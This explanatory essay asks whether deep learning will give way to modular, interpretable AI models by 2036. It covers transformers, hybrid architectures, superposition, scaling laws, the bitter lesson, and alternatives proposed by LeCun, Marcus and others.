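# Will deep learning give way to more modular and interpretable AI models within a decade?

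## What deep learning is and what it would mean to replace it

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence. Developers start with a neural network, a program full of adjustable numbers, and change those numbers little by little until the network's output fits a large body of examples. The word "deep" refers to the many layers of calculation between input and output. Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 are built this way, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Their developers choose the network's design, the data and the measure of error, but they do not choose what each number ends up doing and mostly cannot explain it afterwards.

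Some researchers therefore want models made of separate parts with known functions, which a person could inspect and repair. Whether such models will replace today's by the end of 2036 depends partly on what "deep learning" means. The term covers several things that can change independently, and a forecast that doesn't distinguish them is hard to test.

### How training works

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Training changes the weights but not the arrangement of neurons and layers.

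To train a network, developers need a score for how wrong it is, called the loss. The smallest possible network has a single weight w that multiplies its input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 3, and w starts at 0.5. The network outputs 1, so it is off by 2, and the squared error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to w as 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The slope is negative, so raising w lowers the error. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Another step brings the weight to 1.14 and the error to about 0.52.

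A large network goes through the same step for billions of weights at once. The backpropagation algorithm makes this practical by working back from the output layer by layer, reusing what it has already computed. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The procedure does not reward weights for being meaningful to people.

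Almost all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first is attention. The network computes a "query" for each token, compares it with a "key" from every token it is allowed to use, and uses the resulting scores as weights to average information from those tokens. In "the cat slept because it was tired", attention lets the network use information from "cat" when it processes "it". The second part is a feed-forward block of ordinary neurons, which processes each token separately. In the version that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, call the predominant one today, both parts add their output to a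 running total for each token, and the model predicts the next token from the final total. Unlike older recurrent networks, which had to work through a text one position at a time, a transformer processes all the positions of a training text together. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, and Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in only 3.5 days on eight such chips.

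### Four things under one name

Someone who predicts the end of deep learning may mean the end of the training method, the architecture, the way developers put a model together, or the enormous scale. Each can change while the others stay much the same.

One part of deep learning that could be replaced is the training method. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a small language model trained without gradients. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network with slightly different random changes to the weights, measures how well each copy does, and shifts the weights toward the changes that helped. With enough copies, the model beat a transformer trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same amount of text per step. But the transformer was tiny, with six layers, and the gradient-free model's best loss was 3.40 bits per byte, where blind guessing gives 8 and good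 large language models get below 1. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the gradient-free model was a recurrent network that computes only with whole numbers, not a transformer. The result establishes only that gradients are dispensable at small scale.

The architecture of language models is already changing. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Many developers now build hybrids, which replace some full-attention layers with layers that need less computation because they keep a fixed-size running summary or process only part of the text. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the published designs of language models released since 2022. It lists no hybrids among 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 among 25 from 2024 and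 2025, and 17 among 27 from January to September 2026. Developers still train these hybrids by gradient descent, and a running summary made of thousands of unlabelled numbers is no easier to interpret than attention.

Developers usually train a model as one block, from end to end. *FlexOlmo* (2025) presents an alternative based on a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Normally the experts and the router train jointly on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each expert trains separately on its own dataset, in a way that teaches it to coordinate with the others, and the developers then merge the experts. The experts are still parts of a transformer, and gradient descent still sets their weights.

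Scale can also vary on its own. The models that Tan and colleagues compare include two versions of Qwen3.8, a family of open models. One has 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights) and the other has 2.4 trillion. The larger is almost ninety times the size of the smaller, but both use the same pattern of three summary layers to one attention layer.

An equally opaque architecture could therefore replace the transformer. Whether models become more interpretable depends mostly on how developers put them together and what they reward in training.

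### Modular and interpretable

A model is modular if its parts do distinct jobs and people can train, remove, replace or inspect each one with limited effect on the rest. It is interpretable if a person can say which parts produced a given output and what those parts represent, and can test that explanation by changing those parts. Neither property guarantees the other, although discussions of better AI often mention them together.

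FlexOlmo is modular but not interpretable. An operator can leave out the expert trained on a particular dataset, but the weights inside that expert are unlabelled. The routing doesn't help much either. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers of standard mixtures of experts typically tune the router to spread the load evenly, without regard to meaning. An expert may therefore end up handling an unrelated mix of punctuation, verbs and chemistry.

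A model can also be interpretable without being modular. A short decision tree for loans might have a dozen yes-or-no questions, each depending on the answer before. Anyone can follow it from top to bottom, but removing the first question would disrupt everything below it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, a layer called a concept bottleneck passes the prediction through concepts with human names. The score of each possible next token is the exact sum of each concept's contribution and a remainder that no concept accounts for. The layer's input comes from one large transformer trained as a whole, so the model is readable near its output but no more modular than its rivals.

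Steerling-8B is interpretable by design, whereas most interpretability research is post hoc, meaning it tries to explain a finished network that wasn't trained to be interpretable. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the readable parts lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them changes the result. This distinction matters for a common post-hoc tool called a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal numbers to detect, say, whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those numbers, but the network may not use it.

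Madsen and colleagues turn the idea into five conditions. The variables in the explanation must take part in the computation. The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, how much the output will change when someone alters one of them. The alteration must be of a kind the training prepared the model for, since otherwise the test only shows how the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions. The human description of each variable must be accurate. A variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, in which case the label would mislead even if changing the variable had exactly the predicted effect on the output. Finally, the named variables must together account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with the rest reported.

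These conditions are stricter than most uses of the word "interpretable", and they suit the product of the company that proposed them. They also leave a good deal out. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet all five for particular questions while most of its neurons remain unexplained. Besides using probes, some researchers doing post-hoc work change a finished network's internal parts directly and watch the output. Gao and colleagues accept this as stronger evidence, but doubt that many small findings of this kind add up to an account of the whole model. The field has no agreed measure of interpretability. Researchers often count something convenient instead, such as how few neurons are active, and a network can score well on that even if its active neurons have no particular meaning.

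### Why the neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in a network stand for more than one thing, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a well-known example from an image model, a single neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If every neuron stood for only one thing, reading a network would be tedious but straightforward.

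The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two opposing pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

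Overlapping features interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers at about 31 per cent on each neighbour. The network can filter out this interference if the features seldom occur together. Real networks have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with a few thousand neurons could in principle hold many times more concepts than neurons, with no concept lining up with a single neuron.

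Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" how far their results carry over to real networks. If large models do work this way, their opacity is a by-product of efficient storage, and a design that gives each concept its own place needs more room. If they mostly do not, ordinary networks may be easier to interpret than is commonly thought, and the case for rebuilding them is weaker.

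### The scaling law

Any new design has to compete with a method whose returns are unusually predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. In the notation used from here on:

L(P, D) = L_inf + A/P^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on text, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L_inf is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from too little data. A and B set the size of these two errors, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink.

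Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original formula did not fit them, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula for loss is 1.8172 + 482.01/P^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, this gives a loss of about 1.97. A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data has a loss of about 2.17. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to P times D, so using a hundred times more lowers the loss by only about 0.2, toward a floor of 1.82. Small differences in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do, and companies have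 kept paying for more computing power.

The pattern has held up better than the first set of numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main results hold under three different ways of counting parameters. The pattern also extends beyond models that write from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula, with similar exponents, to models that learn by restoring corrupted text, although those models do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more data and a correspondingly smaller network. Still, the formula is only a fitted curve, and *Skaling* (2026) offers a modified version that, in most comparisons, better predicts training runs left out of the fit.

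Under the formula, a readable design could fall short of an ordinary transformer by having larger avoidable errors or worse exponents. If the exponents match but both avoidable errors are 10 per cent larger, the readable design needs about 1.7 times as much computing power to reach the same loss, using the corrected numbers and the best split between parameters and data. Researchers call that ratio a compute multiplier. In this case it is the same at every scale, so a rich company could pay for the extra computing. If the exponents are worse, the multiplier grows with scale, and a design that looks cheap in a small trial becomes unaffordable at the scale of frontier models.

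### What would count as replacement

The table lists four possible outcomes by the end of 2036, from least change to most.

| Outcome | The strongest widely used models | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| No real change | Transformers or hybrids, trained by gradient descent | Leading models still contain attention, and explaining an output still takes post-hoc detective work |
| New architecture, equally opaque | Gradient-trained networks of another kind | Most leading models have no mechanism for looking back at individual earlier tokens, and they are no easier to explain |
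| Modular and readable | Gradient-trained networks made of parts with known jobs | Outsiders alter or remove a named part and the output changes as predicted, for most of what the model does |
| Gradient training marginal | Systems that owe most of their ability to programs, explicit rules or some other kind of learning | Most of the ability survives when the gradient-trained components are gone |

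The line between no real change and a new architecture is already hard to draw. The machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public wager on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that copies the wager, has shown a 64 per cent chance that it will. On a similar question, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters have put the chance at 98 per cent. Readers can disagree about whether a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers is transformer-like or a successor. It seems best to count hybrids as no real change as long as they keep a way to look up individual earlier tokens. All eleven high-performing open models that Tan and colleagues examined in September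 2026 still had one.

The modular and interpretable outcome requires leading models to be both. Models made of swappable but opaque experts would fall short, as would single-block models with an interpretable final layer, though either would be a step in that direction. Interpretability must also cover enough of a model's predictions. If a company can name the concepts behind only a tenth of them, the model is still largely opaque.

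Gradient training would become marginal only if a method like the evolution strategy above trained the most capable models, or if explicit programs took over most of the work that networks do now. It would not be enough for language models to call on calculators, search engines or proof checkers. Those systems combine learned and hand-written parts, but they could do little without the network.

All four outcomes concern the strongest widely used models, because any other standard makes the question too easy. If success in a niche counted as replacement, it would already have happened, since statisticians were using readable models such as linear regression before deep learning began and will still use them in 2036. If deep learning had to disappear altogether, replacement would be close to impossible, because people keep using old methods wherever they work. Opacity also matters most in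 the most capable and widely used models. A workable rule is to take the ten or so general-purpose models that rank highest in independent rankings among those the public can use, and to speak of replacement when more than half of them have changed in design. Steerling-8B is too small to affect that count yet, however good its design. Kimi K3, the largest open model in Tan and colleagues' comparison, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many.

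The companies with the best closed models publish little about how they build them, which complicates the count. A new architecture could take over inside those companies for some time before outsiders knew. But outsiders would almost certainly notice if the leading models became modular and interpretable, because a model doesn't meet that standard unless outsiders can open and test it.

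## The view that large general-purpose networks will stay

The most conservative forecast for 2036 is that the strongest models will still be large networks trained end to end by gradient descent, with very little in them designed by hand. This forecast is based on a pattern in the history of AI research and on what has happened since 2017 to architectures meant to replace the transformer.

### The bitter lesson

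Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gave the pattern its name. Rich Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The essay is only two pages long and looks back over 70 years of AI. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computing power gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
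2. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first. Later the gains level off, and the additions can even get in the way of using more computing power.
3. Search (trying out many possibilities) and learning keep improving as computing power grows.
4. Therefore search and learning win in the end, usually over an approach that researchers liked better.

An example with invented numbers shows how the reversal happens. Let C be the available computing power. A program full of expert knowledge gets 20 + 10/C per cent of cases wrong, and a general learning program gets 10 + 40/√C per cent wrong. At C = 1 the error rates are 30 per cent for the expert program and 50 per cent for the general one, so a sensible researcher would back the expert program. At C = 16 the two are about level. At C = 100 the expert program still gets 20.1 per cent wrong, while the general one gets 14 per cent wrong.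 The argument depends on the expert program's error rate levelling off at a higher value. If expert knowledge only saved a fixed share of the computing power, the expert program would always stay ahead.

Sutton's examples support this unevenly. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a huge number of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. But Deep Blue also scored positions with thousands of features that its engineers had picked with grandmasters' help. So the match showed that a lot of search plus some chess knowledge beats a little search plus a lot of knowledge. Stockfish, the leading chess program, is better evidence. It added a small neural network for scoring positions in 2020, and its developers removed the hand-written scoring three years later.

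Go is the clearest example. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat the earlier version 100 games to 0.

Sutton recalls a speech recognition competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Many entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which use statistics to estimate what sequence of words probably produced a recording. Deep learning has since displaced those models. The example supports the view that general methods beat ones built on human knowledge, but it also shows that a successful general method can be replaced by a more general one.

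Sutton notes that modern vision networks no longer use hand-designed edge and shape detectors and keep little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. In 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, showed that even convolution was optional by cutting images into patches and feeding them to a nearly standard transformer. The transformer did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images but better after training on 300 million, as Sutton's argument predicts. But other researchers later found that updated convolutional networks could perform about as well at large scale. These results are good evidence that vision systems can do without built-in structure, but weaker evidence that such structure limits their performance.

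Sutton chose his four examples himself, so they are not a fair sample, and systematic studies are scarce. The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* cites a review of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. But the review shows only what researchers chose to work on, which could reflect fashion. The entry also cites something closer to a real test, a comparison within reinforcement learning in which general methods for keeping gradient training stable clearly beat improvements designed for that field.

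Sutton's essay supports a forecast for 2036 only if today's networks remain the best general method for another decade and a modular, readable design counts as the kind of built-in knowledge that loses to general methods. The essay establishes neither premise. Sutton warns against building in the *contents* of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, and recommends building in only the methods that discover them. A design that sets aside separate places for concepts but leaves training to fill them lies somewhere between the two. Sutton also concedes that using human knowledge and using computing power "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to.

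### What became of attention's rivals

The transformer has had plenty of challengers, because attention is expensive in memory as well as computation. To look back at earlier text, a model has to store a key and a value for every token in every attention layer, and this store grows with the length of the text. Most challengers keep a running summary instead. In a state-space layer such as Mamba, the summary h changes with each new token x roughly like this:

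h_new = a × h_old + b × x

The network computes a and b from the current token, so it can learn what to keep and what to let fade. Memory use stays constant however long the text gets, but the network gradually loses old details. If a were 0.9 at every step, only about half a per cent of a token's contribution would be left after 50 more tokens.

Challengers to the transformer are usually combined with it, as in IBM's Granite 4.0, a family of open models from October 2025. According to The Decoder, its hybrid versions have nine Mamba-2 layers for every transformer layer. IBM kept some attention because transformers are still better at learning from examples in the prompt, a task that benefits from exact recall of earlier text. Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0*, the company's own announcement, promises much lower memory use with no loss of performance. In an internal test that SiliconANGLE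 (2025) describes, the 7-billion-parameter hybrid needed 15 gigabytes of memory, a sixth of what IBM's previous 8-billion-parameter model used.

IBM therefore replaced about nine-tenths of the attention layers but kept gradient descent, next-token prediction and the blocks of ordinary neurons. Its two larger hybrids also use a mixture of experts, as many transformers do. According to SiliconANGLE, IBM attributed most of the improvement in accuracy to advances in training, not to the new layers. The new layers made the models cheaper to run but no easier to interpret.

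Hybrid architectures also appeal to developers for reasons other than cost. The research institute Ai2 built Olmo Hybrid to be almost identical to its earlier Olmo 3 7B apart from the architecture, which makes the pair unusually good for comparing architectures. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* says the developers chose a layer called Gated DeltaNet partly on theoretical grounds, because it can learn features that neither attention nor Mamba can.

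The much larger Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, uses a relative of that layer. The layer's summary is a matrix M that works like a small address book. For each token, the network computes a key k and a value v. It first fades M a little, then looks up what M already holds under k, and writes in only the difference:

M_new = M + β × (v − Mk) × kᵀ

Here β sets the strength of the correction, and kᵀ is the key written as a row. If k has length 1 and β is 1, looking up k afterwards returns exactly v. This "delta rule" overwrites stale entries instead of adding new ones to them. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 layers that use this rule and 24 attention layers. He describes the model as essentially a scaled-up version of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters to K3's 2.8 trillion. Only the 24 attention layers have a store that grows with the text, so the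 store for about a million tokens takes up roughly 29 gigabytes. It would take up about 112 gigabytes if all 93 layers were like those 24.

Although Kimi K3 replaces attention in three-quarters of its usual role, it also uses attention in a new one. An ordinary transformer adds up its layers' outputs, whereas Kimi K3 uses attention scores to set how much earlier layers contribute. Raschka reports that this adds about 4 per cent to the cost of training and improves the model slightly.

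The other large open models of late 2026 differ considerably in detail. The table draws on the fact sheets in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which Raschka compiles from published designs.

| Model (2026) | Parameters | How its layers use earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 2.8 trillion | 69 running-summary layers, 24 sparse-attention layers |
| Meituan's largest model (November) | 1.6 trillion | Sparse attention throughout |
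| Mistral's largest model (October) | 1 trillion | Sparse attention throughout |
| Muse Spark Open, from Meta (October) | 816 billion | 46 layers attend to nearby text only, 16 to all of it |
| Tencent Hy4 (November) | 770 billion | Sparse attention throughout |
| InclusionAI's 72-layer Ling (October) | 560 billion | 63 running-summary layers, 9 attention layers |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from NVIDIA (October) | 120 billion | 40 Mamba-2 layers, 8 attention layers |

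Sparse attention still stores something for every earlier token, but it selects a limited number to use at each step. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses at most 2,048, and the rest remain available for the next step.

The gallery has 29 designs dated from September to 23 November 2026, and all 29 contain attention. Only two let every layer attend to the whole text, as the original transformer did. Seven mix attention with another kind of layer, which is how Raschka uses the word "hybrid". Tan and colleagues' higher count also includes models that limit some layers to part of the text. The gallery is one person's selection, but it doesn't exclude attention-free models. Raschka added one in March, xLSTM 7B, though it is much smaller than the models in the table (*LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, 2026).

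Large general-purpose networks have absorbed other rival ideas too. For years researchers proposed running the same layers repeatedly instead of stacking new ones. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, now runs its 28 middle layers twice but otherwise has a familiar design. Meituan's model keeps about 135 billion of its parameters in lookup tables indexed by short strings of tokens. This makes the model slightly easier to interpret, because anyone can see which entry it fetched, but each entry is still a list of unlabelled numbers.

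In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes how similar GPT-2, from 2019, still looks to models released six years later, and asks whether the field has been "polishing the same architectural foundations". By late 2026 the changes were larger than that phrase suggests, but developers made nearly all of them to save memory or computing power, and kept whatever worked.

### Whether the recipe still pays

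People replace a method faster when it stops improving, and large general-purpose networks are still improving. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the previous generation. Extended to early November 2026, the trend line gave a score of about 168, with a likely range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, a record and the top of that range, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

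The faster rise began with reasoning models, which learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of working before they answer. These models are the existing kind of network trained in a new way, which supports the view that such networks will stay. But Epoch AI's figures suggest that progress would have been much slower without the new training. The approach has lasted partly because developers keep adding to it.

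The companies with the highest-scoring models do not publish their designs, so in principle they could be using something quite different. Kimi K3, a published hybrid trained by gradient descent, makes this less likely to matter. It scored 157 in July 2026, a level that the best closed models had passed in early March. A secret architecture could therefore explain at most a lead of about four months.

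Large networks have also done well outside the benchmarks. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports that in autumn 2026 a team of 1,000 Claude Fable 5.2 agents produced a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Its sister model Opus 5.5 had completed 26 per cent in 18 hours. Mathematicians had started the same job in 2024 and expected it to take several years. The checking program consists of explicit rules, so the whole system isn't purely neural, but the program only accepts or rejects steps that the networks propose. Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

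Robotics may be another example of Sutton's pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test that uses a simulated two-armed robot, and beat most systems built specifically to control robots. An Anthropic employee commented that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". It's a little early to conclude that, because some specialised systems still did better and a simulation is easier than a real kitchen.

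### Lock-in, and Sutton's own doubts

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) interprets the same history differently. Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its day, whether or not it is the best idea available. Neural networks are a prime example. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but these took off only around 2012, after graphics chips made for video games proved good at the arithmetic. Hooker cites a 2012 project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and another a year later that needed only two cores and four graphics chips. A better idea may now be held back because it doesn't suit current chips and software, as neural networks were for two decades.

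The hybrids show signs that challengers to the transformer are absorbed when they run well on hardware designed for it. Mamba-2 reworks Mamba to turn more of the calculation into large matrix multiplications, which current chips do fastest. VentureBeat reports that IBM released a transformer-only Granite 4.0 alongside the hybrid versions, for platforms that were not yet ready for Mamba.

Bernard Koch and David Peterson add a social explanation in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of the field based on interviews and computational analysis. They trace the field's uniformity to the late 1980s, when American government funders began to reward measurable accuracy on shared datasets. These benchmarks made progress visible and let newcomers contribute quickly, but they also discouraged work on approaches that initially score lower. An interpretable model that scores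 two points lower looks like a failure because the benchmarks don't measure interpretability.

Both arguments are plausible accounts of the past, but they do little to undermine the forecast. It would still be correct if transformers stayed dominant because chips, software and careers had grown up around them. Anyone who expects a change by 2036 has to explain what would break this lock-in. The hybrids also suggest that the lock-in is weaker than the term implies. IBM was shipping Mamba-based models less than two years after the first Mamba paper, and Moonshot scaled its own alternative from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion within about a year. Companies will rebuild much of a model to save memory, but so far nobody has offered them a more interpretable design with a comparable saving.

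A more awkward objection comes from Sutton, who doubts that language models follow the bitter lesson at all. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he granted that they use enormous amounts of computing power but pointed out that they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. On this reading, text from the internet helps language models at first but eventually limits them, as expert knowledge did with early chess programs.

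Text is data rather than design, since nobody decides where in the network a piece of knowledge should go, but that doesn't remove the ceiling. A better reply to Sutton is that the leading models no longer learn only by imitation. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lets a model find solutions that no person wrote down, and the index began to climb faster when developers adopted it. This answers perhaps half of Sutton's objection, because these models still start from human text and mostly stop learning once they are released.

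If Sutton is right, language models will lose out, but interpretable models will not benefit. A system that learned everything from its own experience would probably still be a large network trained by gradient descent. It would also have even less structure supplied by people, and Sutton considers the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex".

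## The view that something else will take over

Sutton is one of several prominent researchers who expect today's language models to lose their lead. Their overlapping complaints are that these models need far more data than people do, mostly stop learning once released, and may pick up surface patterns where a person would grasp a rule.

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, illustrates the first complaint with driving. Its writer qualified for a Florida licence after 50 supervised hours, while the AI that drives Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair because a teenager has already spent about sixteen years seeing and moving, but at 30 miles an hour, Waymo's real mileage would still take about 70 times as many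 hours as a sixteen-year-old has been awake.

The critics disagree about what to do. The table sorts them by what each would drop.

| Critic | What would go | What would replace it | What gradient descent would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Predicting the next piece of text | Predicting abstract states of the world | Train the whole system |
| Gary Marcus | Reliance on networks alone | Networks combined with explicit rules | Train the networks |
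| François Chollet | Networks as the main problem-solvers | A search for short programs that solve the task | Train the network that guides the search |
| Pathway, a start-up | The transformer and written-out reasoning | BDH, a network with a brain-inspired memory | Set the permanent weights |
| Steven Byrnes | Language models as the route to human-level AI | A learning algorithm like the brain's | Unclear |

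The first four would all keep gradient training, and Byrnes's proposal leaves the question open. Their main complaints are also about deep learning's limited abilities rather than its opacity, so any of them could turn out to be right without AI becoming easier to understand.

### Predicting states instead of text

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he accepts that predicting the next word works well for text. The vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every word a probability, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. In a film of a tree in the wind, thousands of leaves move unpredictably, and a model that has to predict every pixel wastes resources on them.

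His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which consists of two networks. An encoder E turns what the system sees into a list of numbers, and a predictor P estimates the list for what comes next. Training reduces this error:

error = |P(E(x), a) − E(y)|²

Here x is the current view, y is the next one, and a is an action, such as moving a robot's arm. The system never has to redraw the picture, so the encoder can represent a tree without its leaves. The danger is what LeCun calls collapse, where the encoder gives the same output for every picture, such as the number 7, and the predictions are perfect but useless. Developers guard against this in several ways, such as penalising an encoder whose output varies too little.

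A system with a good predictor can plan by encoding the present scene and the goal, trying out sequences of actions in the predictor, and picking the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun argues that a pure language model can't do this because it doesn't search. He adds that experts can never write enough example answers to cover all the questions people ask.

There is modest evidence for JEPA. Transformer describes a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 that moved unfamiliar objects on command, but notes that such planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Investors are more confident. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, sought about €500 million when Fortune (2025) reported on it, and raised $1.03 billion, according to Patience (2026) in *Yann LeCun's AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*.

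Language models have improved at things LeCun expects them to do badly, including the simulated robot tasks on which Claude Fable 5.2 beat most specialised systems. His argument also applies less and less to the leading models. He concedes that a system that generates many candidate answers and picks the best is searching, and he no longer counts it as a pure language model.

If LeCun is right, a new architecture will probably replace current models but be just as opaque, because gradient descent determines what the encoder's numbers represent and nobody labels them.

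### Adding rules to networks

*Deep Learning*, a paper by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus from the end of 2017, listed ten concerns about the method, including how much data it needs. If someone defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, a person can say at once whether they have one, because the definition works like a rule with a variable and applies to any sister, including one they have never met. The networks of the time needed thousands of examples to learn a category.

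Another concern was that networks learned something shallower than they seemed to. DeepMind's Atari system appeared to discover that tunnelling through the wall was the best way to win the game Breakout, but a more efficient successor failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. In a reading comprehension test, adding one irrelevant sentence to each passage cut the average accuracy of sixteen networks from 75 to 36 per cent.

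Marcus concluded that deep learning needed a supplement, though he thought it "not likely to disappear, nor should it". He has long favoured neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logic.

The schmister example is now out of date. When a prompt defines a new word, a current language model will use it correctly. The model learned to do this from trillions of words of training text, however, so Marcus was wrong about what networks could learn to do but still has a point about how much data they need.

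One example of a neurosymbolic system is the small Sudoku solver in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026). The program gives a transformer an explicit list of the digits still possible in each of the 81 squares. At each step the transformer rates every remaining digit, and the program crosses out those rated below about 10 per cent. If that doesn't solve the puzzle, the program fills in one square with the transformer's best guess and continues. If it detects a contradiction, it abandons that attempt.

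Davis and colleagues' Sudoku system, with only 800,000 parameters, solved 99.999 per cent of 422,786 very hard puzzles. It gave a wrong answer in 4 of 1.27 million attempts, and otherwise either solved the puzzle or left it unfinished. People can read the list of candidates after every step, but they can't see why the transformer crossed out a particular digit. Hand-written Sudoku programs guarantee that every deduction is valid, but this system doesn't, because it learned its rules for crossing out digits by gradient descent.

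### Who can claim the checked proofs

Both the neurosymbolic camp and the scaling camp claim systems that pair a network with a proof checker as examples of their own approach. In Lean, a widely used checker, a proof is a piece of code, and a small core program accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. To prove that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers, a network might propose induction on b. Lean then lists the two cases left to prove, and the network tries to prove each one. If a step is invalid, Lean rejects it and the network tries another. Developers can also reward the network during training for proofs that Lean accepts, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof in 2024.

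Supporters of neurosymbolic AI point out that explicit rules guarantee that the result is correct. Supporters of scaling answer that the checker applying those rules only indicates whether the network has succeeded, much as the rules of Go determined the winner of AlphaGo Zero's games. One way to judge between these views is to remove the network and the checker in turn and see how much ability is left.

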